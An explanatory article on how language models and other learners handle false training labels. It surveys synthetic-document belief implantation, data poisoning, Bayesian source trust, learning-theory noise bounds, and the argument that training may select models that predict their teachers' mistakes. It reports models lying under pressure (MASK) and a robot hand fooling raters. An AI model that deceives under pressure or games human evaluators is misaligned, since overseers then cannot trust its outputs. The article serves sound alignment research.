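# Learning from false labels given by a trusted teacher

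## What it means to learn from a false label

A machine learning system learns from examples labeled with answers, which people or other programs supply. Some of those answers are false, through carelessness or by design. Researchers who study learning from false labels ask whether the system comes to rely on them and whether it can detect that something is wrong.

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn from ordinary text that cakes bake at about 350°F. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to change this belief in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They had another model write about 40,000 documents, including textbook passages, news articles and academic papers, all set in a world where professional bakers use 450°F. Then they trained Llama further on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. This method is called synthetic document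 finetuning, and it often works. The retrained model tends to use the false temperature even in contexts far removed from the question "how hot should the oven be?"

Here, Llama is the learner and the researchers, through their documents, are its teacher. A label is any training signal that presents an answer as correct, such as each statement that a cake needs 450°F. Other examples are the word "cat" attached to a photograph, a sentence in an encyclopaedia, a rater's preference for one reply over another, and a numerical reward. A teacher is trusted if the training procedure treats its labels as correct without checking them. This doesn't imply that the learner has any attitude towards the teacher, or that the teacher deserves the trust.

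### Where labels enter training

Developers train a language model in stages (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). In the first stage, pretraining, the model processes an immense amount of text, much of it from the internet, and learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the objective as maximising the sum of log p over the text, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The label is therefore the next token. If a web page reads "bake the cake at 450", pretraining treats "450" as the right answer.

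The second stage, supervised finetuning, uses almost the same arithmetic on different text. People write example answers to sample requests, and training raises the probability of each answer given its request. The label is the whole written answer, so a contractor who writes a cake recipe with the wrong temperature has supplied a false label.

Reinforcement learning comes third, and its labels are scores. The model produces an answer, something grades it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) distinguishes two sources for the grade. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those preferences and grade new answers. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train on the comparisons directly. In reinforcement learning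 with verifiable rewards, a verifier, usually a fixed rule, compares the model's answer with a reference answer. A false label can therefore be a rater's mistaken preference or a wrong reference answer.

Pretraining and finetuning show the model the false answer, so it can learn 450°F without ever having produced it, whereas a reward only grades answers the model itself produces. If the answer key wrongly lists 450°F and the model answers 350°F on every attempt, all attempts score zero and training has nothing to reinforce. Wrong rewards can therefore reinforce a false answer only if the model already gives it some of the time.

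### Believing a claim and repeating it

Whether language models have beliefs is contentious, and much of the research avoids the dispute by defining belief through behaviour. In *Enriching a Model's Notion of Belief using a Persistent Memory* (2021), a system appears to believe a claim if it acts as if the claim were true, which makes belief a matter of degree. A model that believes eagles are birds should say so however the question is phrased, and should also say that, by implication, eagles lay eggs and have feathers.

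*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses a weaker definition, adopted from Schwitzgebel, under which a model believes a claim if it consistently outputs the claim, or text to the same effect, when directly asked. This is easy to test, but a model that had only learned to recite "450°F" would pass. Research on false labels most needs to distinguish such recitation from belief, so a stronger definition is more useful. On that definition, a model believes a claim if it relies on it across different questions and tasks, beyond repeating it when asked. Slocum and colleagues test for this by asking their cake model to write code for a smart oven, or to estimate a bakery's budget for equipment maintenance. Both tasks depend on baking temperature, though neither request mentions it; the budget depends on it because hotter ovens wear out differently. The researchers also check whether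 the model maintains the claim when challenged, and whether its internal activations represent the claim as they represent true statements. They check the activations with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property such as truth from them.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether "belief" is more than a manner of speaking when applied to a model. They gave models 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, working out hidden roles in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked 16 different questions, some requesting a probability and others a decision or a bet. If a model holds something like a belief about a case, a single number between 0 and 1, its degree of belief, should account for all 16 responses. Smolin and Wilder inferred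 that number from one kind of response and used it to predict the other kind. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked outcomes correctly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. The test covers only yes-or-no unknowns and doesn't establish what a belief is. But the results give a reason to expect that when training changes a capable model's belief, the change will show up in its decisions as well as its answers.

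Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, also define belief as behaving as if one believes, but they point out that behaviour alone cannot prove belief, because training can teach a model to talk as though it believed. After rewarding a model for using a false fact without mentioning where the fact came from, they could no longer treat its silence about the source as good evidence of belief, so they also examined its internal activations.

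### Four responses to a false label

Go back to the cake documents. What might a learner do with them?

A model trained on false labels might come to believe them. If it learned 450°F in place of 350°F, it would use the new figure in the oven code, the maintenance budget and advice on kitchen safety, and it would stop using the old one or treat it as a common misconception. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) calls this internalising a statement. In the paper's example, a model trained on "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" sends people to Rome when they ask the way to the tower.

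Or the learner might memorise the label as an isolated exception, giving the false answer when a question closely resembles the training text and otherwise behaving as before. Slocum and colleagues found something close to this when they varied the diversity of the training documents while keeping their number at 40,000. The model did about as well on direct questions when every document paraphrased a single description of the false world as when the documents came from many different prompts. However, only the varied documents led it to use the claim properly when reasoning about related matters. The difference was one of degree, so calling the paraphrased claim an isolated exception would overstate the result, but a model can recall a false label without integrating it to the same extent.

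A third possibility is that the learner says the false thing without believing it, as people do when they read aloud. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, use the example of Robin, who says "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." This is absurd as a sincere statement, but it makes sense if the first half is a line that a teacher has asked her to read from a worksheet. Most of the 12 models they tested responded to the difference. This doesn't settle whether a model makes the same distinction about its own statements, but something similar does happen. When Sutradhar and Roger placed a false fact in an ordinary model's instructions, the model sometimes went along with it, and when it did, it almost always attributed the fact to the instructions.

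In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measure lying separately from false belief. They take a model's belief to be the answer it gives consistently when nothing pushes it towards a falsehood. To find it, they ask a neutral question three times, adding two indirect questions for yes-or-no claims, and record no belief if the answers disagree. Then they put the model under pressure, for instance by asking it to write a press statement for someone who would prefer a different fact. The model is inaccurate if its belief is false, and it lies if it contradicts its belief so that others will accept what it says. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but were, if anything, less honest under pressure. So a model can know the truth without stating it, and a teacher who rewards falsehoods may end up with a model that does this. Such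 a model is easy to confuse with one that has memorised an isolated exception, since both give the false answer in one place and the true one elsewhere. To tell them apart, one can ask the same question without the pressure or the audience. A model that was lying should then give the true answer, while one that memorised an exception should still give the false one.

Finally, the learner might discount the teacher and learn less from whatever that teacher says. Krasheninnikov and colleagues showed that this can arise from ordinary training. They gave famous people random aliases and trained a small model on two kinds of text: definitions saying who each alias stood for, and questions and answers about the aliases. Each definition began with one of two meaningless tags. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the second never did. The researchers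 then trained the model on new definitions under both tags, without any accompanying questions and answers. All the new definitions were true, but the model learned more from those with the first tag, which suggests that it discounted the second because of its earlier unreliability. The effect was small, and even in the first round the model learned something from the definitions that were always wrong.

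### Kinds of error, kinds of teacher

How a learner can respond depends largely on how the labels go wrong. Random errors follow no pattern that the learner could predict. If a tired typist enters 530°F in one recipe and 250°F in another but gets most of the rest right, the errors are scattered and 350°F still stands out as the most common label. A consistent error follows a rule. If an annotator sincerely believes that cakes need a hot oven and always marks 450°F as correct, the learner can predict the labels well, but the better it predicts them, the further it gets from the truth. An adversary chooses which labels to corrupt based on the effect he wants. He might change only the labels on recipes that mention one brand of oven, so that a general test of the model's baking knowledge would not reveal the problem. Deliberately inserting harmful examples like these, usually from outside the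 organisation that trains the model, is called data poisoning.

Consistent errors do not imply a malicious teacher, because a careless teacher can be consistent too. A rater who is short of time and always prefers the longer answer follows a rule as consistently as a saboteur would, and a misconception shared by all the raters looks like agreement in the data. This matters for human feedback, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes as a problem of inferring a hidden reward from noisy and possibly heterogeneous preferences. Adding raters tends to average out noise but does not remove a bias they share. A teacher who gives false labels deliberately may also mean no harm. Slocum and colleagues, who were training the model themselves, chose 450°F on purpose.

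### Why trust matters

None of the objectives above has a term for the chance that a label is wrong. The update uses the next token, the written answer or the reward as given and does not check whether they are correct. Developers filter their data before training and test their models afterwards, and either step may catch a false label.

Gradient training, taken one example at a time, corrects a model most strongly where the label contradicts what the model has learned, whereas a careful reader who came across a surprising claim would want to know more about the source. For a model trained to predict tokens, a single example pushes up the score of the labelled token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is again the probability that the model gave it. If the model gives "450" a 1% chance of coming next, 1 − p is 0.99. If training has already raised that chance to 90%, 1 − p is only 0.10.

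Any doubt must therefore come from the rest of the data or from what the learner already knows. Other examples may contradict the label or, as with the tags, expose a source as unreliable. A capable model doesn't always apply its own knowledge, even when a falsehood is clearly marked. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every training document that the text was synthetic and was meant to make language models believe something false. The notice weakened the implanted belief when the claim flatly contradicted basic knowledge of the world, but made little or no difference to more plausible claims. The models could understand the notice, since they spotted it and recognised the documents as false when asked outright whether the documents were trustworthy. An instruction in training conversations to pretend that the false facts were true did prevent the belief from forming, apparently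 by letting the model learn the falsehood as a role.

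## How a rational learner should weigh a trusted teacher's false claim

When a teacher makes a surprising claim that a learner cannot check, the claim may be true, or the teacher may be less reliable than the learner supposed. According to probability theory, a rational learner should raise its credence (the probability it assigns) in both explanations, by amounts given by Bayes' rule. Under this rule, the learner's credence in a hypothesis after seeing evidence is proportional to its credence beforehand multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis were true.

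### One assertion, two updates

Suppose a teacher answers yes-or-no questions. The learner thinks there is a 0.9 probability that she is careful and gets 99% of answers right, and a 0.1 probability that she is careless, guesses, and gets half right. The learner gives a credence of 0.01 to the claim that cakes bake best at 450°F, and assumes that the best oven temperature is independent of whether the teacher is careful. The teacher then says that the claim is true.

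If the claim is true, the probability that she says so is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.941. If it is false, the probability is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059. Her assertion is therefore about 16 times likelier if the claim is true, and the learner's credence in the claim becomes

0.01 × 0.941 / (0.01 × 0.941 + 0.99 × 0.059) ≈ 0.14.

The same assertion is also evidence about her. A careful teacher would make it if the claim were true and she got it right (0.01 × 0.99), or if it were false and she slipped (0.99 × 0.01), which comes to 0.0198 in all. A careless teacher would make it half the time. The learner's trust, meaning its credence that she is careful, becomes

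0.9 × 0.0198 / (0.9 × 0.0198 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.26.

So the learner still thinks that the claim is probably false, and it now thinks that the teacher is probably careless.

Suppose she now says that a bakery the learner has never heard of opened before 1950. The learner starts with a credence of 0.5, and her assertion raises it to 0.94. Its trust in her doesn't change, because it would expect both a careful teacher and a careless one to say "before 1950" half the time. If the bakery actually opened in 1962, the learner is now 94% sure of a falsehood and trusts her as much as before.

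| Credence in the claim before | Credence in the claim after | Trust in the teacher after (0.90 before) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Learners fail to detect false claims on the topics they know least about. A learner who already leans towards a false claim, as in the bottom row, even trusts the teacher more after hearing it from her, so a misconception they share can reinforce itself.

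The learner's distrust is only as reliable as its prior knowledge, because the calculation is the same whether the claim is true or false. If cakes did bake best at 450°F, the learner would still lose trust in the teacher, who had just corrected its mistake.

Trust also connects unrelated claims. Suppose the teacher vouches first for the bakery's date and then for the cake temperature. Her second assertion cuts the learner's trust to 0.26, which lowers its credence in the bakery's date from 0.94 to 0.63. A rational learner therefore has some protection even on subjects it knows nothing about, provided the teacher also makes mistakes on subjects the learner knows well. Adults appear to revise their beliefs about both the claim and the source in simple scenario experiments. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018)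 examines this two-way influence.

### Fixed trust and repeated claims

If the learner in the cake example has a fixed credence of 1 that the teacher is careful, nothing can lower its trust in her. Her assertion is then 99 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so the learner's credence in the claim rises from 0.01 to 0.5. If the learner also takes her to be infallible, a single assertion raises its credence to 1 for any claim it had not ruled out completely. A training procedure that treats every label as correct makes this assumption.

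A subtler mistake is to treat each repetition of a claim as independent evidence. Suppose the teacher makes the cake claim three times. If she settled on an answer once and is reciting it, the second and third assertions add no information. If she worked the answer out afresh each time, they add some, but less than claims from different teachers would, because all three of her answers depend on whether she is careful. A learner that makes this mistake and multiplies the odds by 16 each time ends up nearly certain.

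| Assertions so far | She repeats one answer | She works it out afresh each time | The learner wrongly counts each as a separate teacher's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.98 |

The numbers in the last column would be correct for three teachers who reached their conclusions independently, but they are badly wrong for one teacher or for three who copied the same website.

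### Telling ignorance from deceit

The worst teacher so far only guesses, but a liar who wants to be wrong every time has to know the right answer. Suppose we add a deceitful teacher who knows as much as the careful one but always asserts the opposite of what she believes, so she is right only 1% of the time. The learner starts with credences of 0.90 that its teacher is careful, 0.09 that she is careless and 0.01 that she is deceitful. It then asks her four questions that it can already answer.

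If she gets two of the four wrong, the learner should be 98% sure that she is careless. If she gets all four wrong, deceit becomes the more likely explanation, with probability 0.63 against 0.37 for carelessness, even though the learner began by thinking carelessness nine times more likely. The learner should then treat her next claim as evidence for the opposite. If she says the bakery opened before 1950, the learner's credence that it did should fall from 0.5 to 0.19. Believing the opposite of what a liar says works this well only on yes-or-no questions, because with four possible answers, a known liar's claim rules out only one.

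Young children face the same problem whenever an adult names something for them. Shafto, Eaves and colleagues (2012) built a Bayesian model of it in *Epistemic trust*, in which an informant is either knowledgeable or not, and either helpful or not. A knowledgeable informant always knows the right label, while an ignorant one believes a random label is right. A helpful informant chooses what to say so that the child will share the informant's belief, and an unhelpful one chooses so that the child won't. From the label alone, the child has to infer the object's real name and the informant's knowledge and intent together.

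Shafto and colleagues compared the model with four experiments that other psychologists had run on three- and four-year-olds. In one, two people named familiar things such as a ball or a shoe, one more accurately than the other, and the child then chose whom to ask about an unfamiliar object. Four-year-olds strongly preferred someone who had always been right to someone who had always been wrong, but had little or no preference between someone who was right 75% of the time and someone who was right 25% of the time. In another, children favoured their own preschool teacher over a stranger but switched to the stranger once the teacher started misnaming things. In a third, several people named a new object, all but one of them agreed, and the children sided with the majority. The model does the same, because people who don't know the answer seldom agree by chance. With four possible labels,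 three people guessing at random all agree one time in 16. Shafto and colleagues note that this reasoning fails if the informants collude.

The fourth experiment, by Mascaro and Sperber, dealt with deceit. A puppet looked under two cups, one of which hid a piece of candy, and then pointed to a cup. Four-year-olds always followed the puppet at first. After the experimenter warned them that it always lied, they chose the other cup about 77% of the time. Three-year-olds went on trusting the puppet after the same warning.

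In the model, the difference comes from the children's prior expectations. Four-year-olds' choices were best fitted by a prior of 0.6 that an informant is helpful, and three-year-olds' by a prior of 0.9. A strong enough expectation of helpfulness can outweigh a direct warning, but Shafto and colleagues point out that the younger children may just not have known what "liar" means. The researchers also assumed that three-year-olds hold their expectations more firmly, and estimated only how favourable those expectations are. In the puppet experiment, they set the four-year-old model's belief in the puppet's helpfulness to 0.1 by hand to represent the warning. The model's match with the children's choices is therefore evidence about how children use the knowledge that someone is lying, but little evidence about whether they can work this out from a run of errors.

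In an experiment by Couillard and Woodward, an informant kept pointing to the cup with no prize under it over ten trials. The informant repeatedly fooled three-year-olds but not four-year-olds, and children did better when the informant marked the cup with an object instead of pointing. In *Parameterizing developmental changes in epistemic trust*, Eaves and Shafto (2016) fitted a version of the same model to 11 studies, including this one, covering ages from eight months to adulthood. They found that expectations about other people's intent changed clearly with age, while reasoning about their knowledge hardly changed. A model can fit children's choices without describing how children make them, and Shafto and colleagues make no claim about the mechanism. In *Preschoolers decide who is knowledgeable, who to inform, and who to trust*, Aboody, Huey and Jara-Ettinger (2022) argue that preschoolers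 do reason about other people's knowledge, using a causal understanding of how knowledge relates to action.

Eaves and Shafto also observe that an ignorant informant's intent is difficult to detect. With four labels it is impossible, because helpful and misleading informants are equally likely to be right. An ignorant person who wants to help says whatever label comes to mind and is right a quarter of the time. An ignorant person who wants to mislead avoids the label that comes to mind and picks another. The avoided label is wrong three-quarters of the time, and in a third of those cases the person picks the right label by accident, so they are also right a quarter of the time.

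Neither model accounts for a teacher who always intends to mislead but sometimes tells the truth in order to deceive, a possibility that Shafto and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the deceitful teacher answers honestly whenever the learner could catch her and lies only about things like the bakery. A long run of correct answers will convince the learner that she isn't careless, but the odds that she is careful rather than deceitful will stay at 90 to 1. Because of her good record, the learner will believe her eventual lie about the bakery with a credence of 0.98, which is higher than if a stranger had told it.

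### Programmers as teachers

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a design for a hypothetical benevolent AI, Yudkowsky (2001) proposed that a young system should learn partly from "programmer affirmations". These are statements its makers type in about matters it has too little experience to judge, and the system weighs them as evidence using Bayes' rule.

In one example, a system starts with a 10% credence that curiosity leads to discoveries. Out of 100,000 possible worlds, the claim is true in 10,000, and the programmer says it is true in 9,000 of those. The programmer mistakenly says it is true in only nine of the 90,000 worlds where it is false. After reading the programmer's affirmation, the system must be in one of 9,009 worlds, and the claim is true in 9,000 of them, so its credence rises to 99.90%. If the programmer instead types nothing, the credence falls from 10% to just under 5%, because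 programmers are more likely to remark on a useful rule than a useless one.

Yudkowsky admits that he made up the numbers, and the result depends almost entirely on one of them, the one-in-10,000 chance that a programmer affirms this claim when it is false. That makes the affirmation 9,000 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, compared with 16 times for the teacher in the cake example. He concludes that the weight of a statement, once made, depends on how unlikely the speaker would have been to make it if it were false. A system that trusted its teachers this much would accept a false affirmation just as readily as a true one.

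In this design, such faith comes from the programmers, who also affirm that their affirmations are reliable. Yudkowsky concedes that this is circular but thinks it harmless if the affirmation is correct, because the system can test it. If it checks 100 statements that the programmers called 95% certain and 95 turn out to be true, the programmers were right about their own reliability. If one in five of the statements they call 99% certain turns out to be wrong, the system will learn to read "99%" as 80%, so they gain nothing by exaggerating. They cannot talk the system out of an independent reason for doubt, since untrustworthy programmers would also describe themselves as trustworthy. If the system learns enough about human nature to suspect, with a probability of 0.2%, that all its programmers' confidence is inflated, no affirmation can raise its confidence above 99.8% unless it finds some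 other reason to trust them.

He treats lies as much worse than mistakes. A programmer's mistake about curiosity gives the system little reason to doubt the error-checking methods that the programmers also supplied, so it can use those methods to find the mistake. But someone who lies about one thing has a motive to corrupt whatever would expose the lie, so the system would have to suspect the claim itself, the checking methods and even its own source code. A single suspected lie might do little damage, but a lie about something fundamental, protected by further lies, could invalidate nearly everything the programmers had taught it. The same retroactive loss of trust lowered the bakery claim to 0.63, on a far smaller scale.

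### A false belief with no speaker

*Fusing AI with Superstition*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, takes the opposite approach and builds in a false belief that the system can never give up. The system would believe that putting five volts on a certain red wire turns parts of human DNA into fluorine. Doing so would actually set off an explosive charge near the system's computer. If the system decided to exterminate humanity, it would use the wire because that would seem so easy, and would destroy itself.

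The plan depends on giving the belief a probability of exactly 1. Nearly everything the system learned about physics would count against the wire, so the evidence would eventually overturn a belief held with any lower probability. At exactly 1, the alternative has a probability of zero, and no evidence can raise it because Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it.

One reader objected that the system would find the post online and recognize the trick. Another participant answered that this confuses a false prior with a lie, and that the designers are building a broken system rather than deceiving it. A lie reaches the system as somebody's statement, and no statement should raise a credence to 1. The false prior is built in before the system sees any evidence, so it doesn't depend on anybody's word. The system could read the whole plan, agree that people who make such plans usually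 use fake wires, and remain certain that this wire was real.

That answer meets the objection about discovery but strengthens others. If contrary evidence cannot change the system's belief about the wire, it will reduce the system's trust in its sensors or its physics. A commenter on *Fusing AI with Superstition* pointed out that a curious system might devote enormous resources to working out why the laws of nature fail around one piece of metal. Another noted that a friendly system would regard the wire as a terrible threat to the people it wanted to protect. In a meteor strike, it might worry more about damage to the bunker around the wire than about the fireball.

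### Where gradient training departs from the model

A false training label comes from outside the learner, as a lie does. But the update that absorbs it doesn't record who vouched for it, so the resulting belief, like the built-in superstition, has no speaker for the learner to doubt later. Further training can still reverse the belief because, unlike the belief about the wire, it never reaches a probability of exactly 1. The standard formula that turns a language model's scores into probabilities gives every option more than zero.

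A surprising label produces a larger update in gradient training, but not in the Bayesian model. In the Bayesian model, the cake teacher's assertion multiplies the odds of any claim by 16, however implausible the learner found it, and the surprise lowers the learner's trust in her. A gradient update has no separate measure of trust to lower, so the surprise only increases the update toward the claim.

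Each training update counts a repeated label as new evidence, so repetition makes a network more confident when it should not. A simple example is a network with a single adjustable score for one yes-or-no claim, trained with a step size of 1 on the label "true". Its probability for the claim rises from 0.01 to 0.03 after one step, 0.46 after five and 0.83 after ten, and it keeps climbing towards 1. The Bayesian learner that hears one answer recited ten times stays at 0.14. Developers can limit the effect by removing duplicates from the data or by stopping training early.

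Over many examples, the usual training objective also pushes a network's probability for a label towards how often teachers give that label in that context, so the probability becomes an estimate of what teachers will say. A Bayesian learner keeps that estimate separate from its estimate of what is true. Before the teacher spoke, it gave a probability of about 0.07 to hearing her endorse 450°F and only 0.01 to 450°F being correct.

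A trained network may still develop something like trust, such as the discounting of the unreliable tag that Krasheninnikov and colleagues observed. But this trust is a learned pattern, and it won't necessarily determine how the network updates next. When a Bayesian learner catches its teacher in a lie, it automatically lowers its credence in everything else she told it. A network that has learned to recognise the same teacher as a liar still retains what it learned from her earlier labels until further training changes its weights.

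## What learning theory proves about random, consistent and malicious errors

A Bayesian learner needs a prior credence in every claim it hears. Learning theory makes a weaker assumption, that the true labels follow one of a known set of rules. It is the mathematical study of how many examples a learner needs to find a rule that is nearly right. If some labels are false, their pattern affects learning more than their number does.

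### Random flips

Suppose a learner has to sort recipes into sound and faulty, and exactly one of 1,000 candidate rules always sorts them correctly. The learner must find a rule that is wrong on less than a fraction ε of recipes, with at most a probability δ of failing. Leslie Valiant introduced this standard, called "probably approximately correct" learning, in 1984.

If every label is true, the learner can discard any rule that a label contradicts. A rule that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of recipes survives one label with probability below 1 − ε, and m labels with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). With N candidate rules, (1/ε) ln(N/δ) labels are therefore enough to keep the probability that any such rule survives below δ. For 1,000 rules, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 100 labels.

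A single false label can break this method by eliminating the right rule. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, analysed a method that tolerates errors. Their teacher gives the wrong label with a fixed probability η, below one half, independently for each example. Their learner keeps the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. A rule that is wrong on a fraction d of recipes disagrees with a label if the rule is wrong and the teacher is right, or the other way round, so its disagreement rate is

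d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η).

The right rule has d = 0 and disagrees with a fraction η of the labels. Every unacceptable rule disagrees with at least η + ε(1 − 2η). The learner has to detect this gap of ε(1 − 2η) from a sample, and the random error in a measured rate shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. Halving the gap therefore quadruples the data required, which is why the number of labels grows as 1/(1 − 2η)². A standard bound on sampling error shows that 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²) labels are enough. With the same 1,000 rules, ε and δ as before, the numbers are:

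| Flip rate η | Disagreement rate of the right rule | Disagreement rate of a rule wrong on 10% of recipes | Data needed, relative to η = 0 | Labels that are enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10% | 1 | 2,100 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 18% | 1.6 | 3,300 |
| 0.3 | 30% | 34% | 6.25 | 13,200 |
| 0.45 | 45% | 46% | 100 | 212,000 |

The last column overstates how many labels are needed, since 100 were enough when the learner knew that they were all true. But the growth with η also appears in tighter bounds. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* extends the result to infinite sets of rules, for which a number of labels proportional to D/(ε(1 − 2η)²) is enough, up to logarithmic factors. D is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the rules can label in every possible combination.

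The learner doesn't have to know η in advance. The right rule disagrees with a fraction η of the labels and every other rule disagrees at least as often, so the lowest disagreement rate is an estimate of η. Angluin and Laird's procedure starts with the guess that η is below 1/4, tests it on fresh labels, and raises the bound to 3/8, 7/16 and so on if the guess fails. Because the errors are assumed to be random, a learner can measure how unreliable its teacher is without already knowing any of the correct answers, which the Bayesian learner could not do.

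These results cover the number of labels needed but not the computing time. Finding the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels can be intractable, even when each rule is just a list of features that a sound recipe must have. Angluin and Laird give an efficient method for one important family of logical rules. It avoids this search by testing each clause of a rule separately.

### Malicious errors

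Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, replace the careless teacher with an adversary. Each time the learner asks for an example, there is a probability β that the adversary supplies it, and he may choose the recipe as well as the label. He knows the right rule and everything the learner has computed so far. Kearns and Li prove that, for almost any set of rules, no learner can guarantee an error below ε unless

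β < ε / (1 + ε).

A learner can guarantee less than 10% error only if an adversary controls less than 9.1% of the examples, and less than 1% error only if he controls less than 0.99%. If he controls 10%, no method can guarantee an error below 11%. When a teacher instead flips 10% of labels at random, the learner only needs 1.6 times as much data as with correct labels.

In the proof, the adversary makes two rules impossible to tell apart. Both rules classify recipe V as sound and recipe X as faulty, but rule 1 classifies U as sound and W as faulty, and rule 2 does the reverse. The learner can ask for sound or faulty examples, and the adversary controls one example in 11. Suppose rule 1 is right, and 90% of genuine sound examples are V and 10% are U. The adversary always presents W as sound, so out of every 11 supposedly sound examples, the learner sees on average nine of V, one of U and one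 of W. If rule 2 is right, 90% of genuine sound examples are V and 10% are W, the adversary inserts U, and the learner sees the same mix. He uses the same method on the faulty examples. The data look identical in both cases, so the learner can only guess how to classify U and W, and a wrong guess gives it an error of 10%.

A learner can overcome random label flips with more data because the flips shrink the gap in observed error between the right rule and its rivals without closing it. At η = 0.45, a gap of ten percentage points shrinks to one, which a large enough sample will still reveal. Kearns and Li's adversary closes the gap, so more data doesn't help the learner tell the right rule from its rival.

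Below the limit, extra data helps, but the number of examples needed rises steeply as the adversary's share, β, approaches ε/(1 + ε). If β is below that limit by a margin Δ, the learner needs at least on the order of ε/Δ² examples, according to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, so halving the margin can quadruple the number needed. Kearns and Li show that keeping the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples is good enough if β is below ε/4 and the sample is large.

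Their theorem concerns worst-case guarantees. The proof uses recipe frequencies chosen to suit the adversary, which a real saboteur may not encounter. The theorem also doesn't rule out that prior knowledge could help. In Bayesian terms, the data are equally probable under both rules, so a learner that had good reason to favour rule 1 beforehand should favour it exactly as much afterwards.

Kearns and Li prove that random mislabelling is subject to the same ε/(1 + ε) limit as malicious errors if the learner sees only recipes labelled sound. Such a learner cannot distinguish a rare sound recipe from a common faulty one that the teacher occasionally labels sound.

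### Consistent errors

Most teachers don't try to mislead the learner, but their mistakes aren't random either. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) calls noise "benign" if it affects all examples in the same way. A teacher with a blind spot makes more mistakes on some examples than on others, so this noise isn't benign in that sense.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 labelled recipes, 100 are for fan ovens. The teacher learned to bake in a conventional oven, and she labels all 100 fan-oven recipes wrong and the other 900 right. The true rule therefore disagrees with 100 of her labels. The teacher's rule, which reverses the true rule's answer for fan ovens and matches it everywhere else, disagrees with none. With 10,000 labels in the same proportions, the true rule would disagree with 1,000 and the teacher's rule still with none. Angluin and Laird's learner would choose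 the teacher's rule and estimate her error rate at zero.

A learner could also fit 100 scattered errors perfectly by memorising them, but this would take much more information than learning one category of exceptions. Identifying which 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong takes about 464 bits, the base-2 logarithm of the number of ways to choose them. Picking out one category from a million takes about 20 bits. With 10,000 labels and the same error rate, the scattered errors take about 4,700 bits, while the category still takes 20. Memorising scattered errors also doesn't help the learner predict the teacher's label for the next recipe, whereas learning the fan-oven exception does.

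The reversed rule still fits her labels better if she mislabels only 60 of the 100 fan-oven recipes. The true rule then disagrees with 60 labels and the reversed rule with 40, although only 6% of all her labels are false. A teacher therefore has to be right more than half the time within every category that the learner can recognise and treat separately, not just on average. Angluin and Laird give an example in which the errors look almost random. A teacher mislabels 60% of a rare kind of example, which makes up a tenth of the data, and 48% of everything else. The true rule disagrees with the 49.2% of her labels that are false, but a rule that gets every rare example wrong disagrees with only 47.2%.

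Adding more labels of the same sort makes the learner more confident in the wrong rule, but adding different ones can help. In the original fan-oven case, 101 correct labels for fan-oven recipes would outnumber the teacher's 100 wrong ones, while any number of correct labels for conventional recipes would leave the fan-oven count unchanged.

### Does training select a rule that predicts the teacher?

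The winning rule in that case is about baking, with one exception. AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano and others have worried about a more general outcome, in which a capable model learns to predict its teachers.

In Christiano's example, people train a model to watch video and answer questions about what happens next, such as whether Alice will take the train home tonight. Two models could fit the labellers' answers. A truth-teller predicts what will happen and reports it. A teacher-predictor also predicts what will happen, but then works out what the labellers would say about it and outputs that. The two agree as long as the labellers are right. If somebody is blackmailing Alice and the labellers wouldn't notice, only the truth-teller will report it.

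The argument that training will produce the teacher-predictor has five premises:

1. The model knows enough about its teachers to predict their answers.
2. Some of the training labels are false in ways that follow a pattern.
3. On those labels, predicting the teacher fits better than telling the truth.
4. Predicting the teacher is simpler than telling the truth, or at least not so much more complex that the better fit fails to compensate.
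5. Training finds the rule with the best combination of fit and simplicity.

Large language models plausibly have enough information about their teachers, since they are pretrained to predict what people write, including mistakes, but a small image classifier doesn't. However, a learner can exploit a blind spot without modeling the person who has it. In 2017, a simulated robot hand trained from scratch on human ratings learned to hover between the camera and a ball, so that it appeared to be holding the ball.

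Whether the labels contain patterned errors depends on the data. Developers can check a small set of labels thoroughly, but some errors will get through if they keep collecting labels for long enough. If the teacher is wrong more often than right in some recognisable category, a model that predicts the teacher's labels will fit the data better than one that predicts the correct answers. As with the fan ovens, this follows from counting how many labels each model matches.

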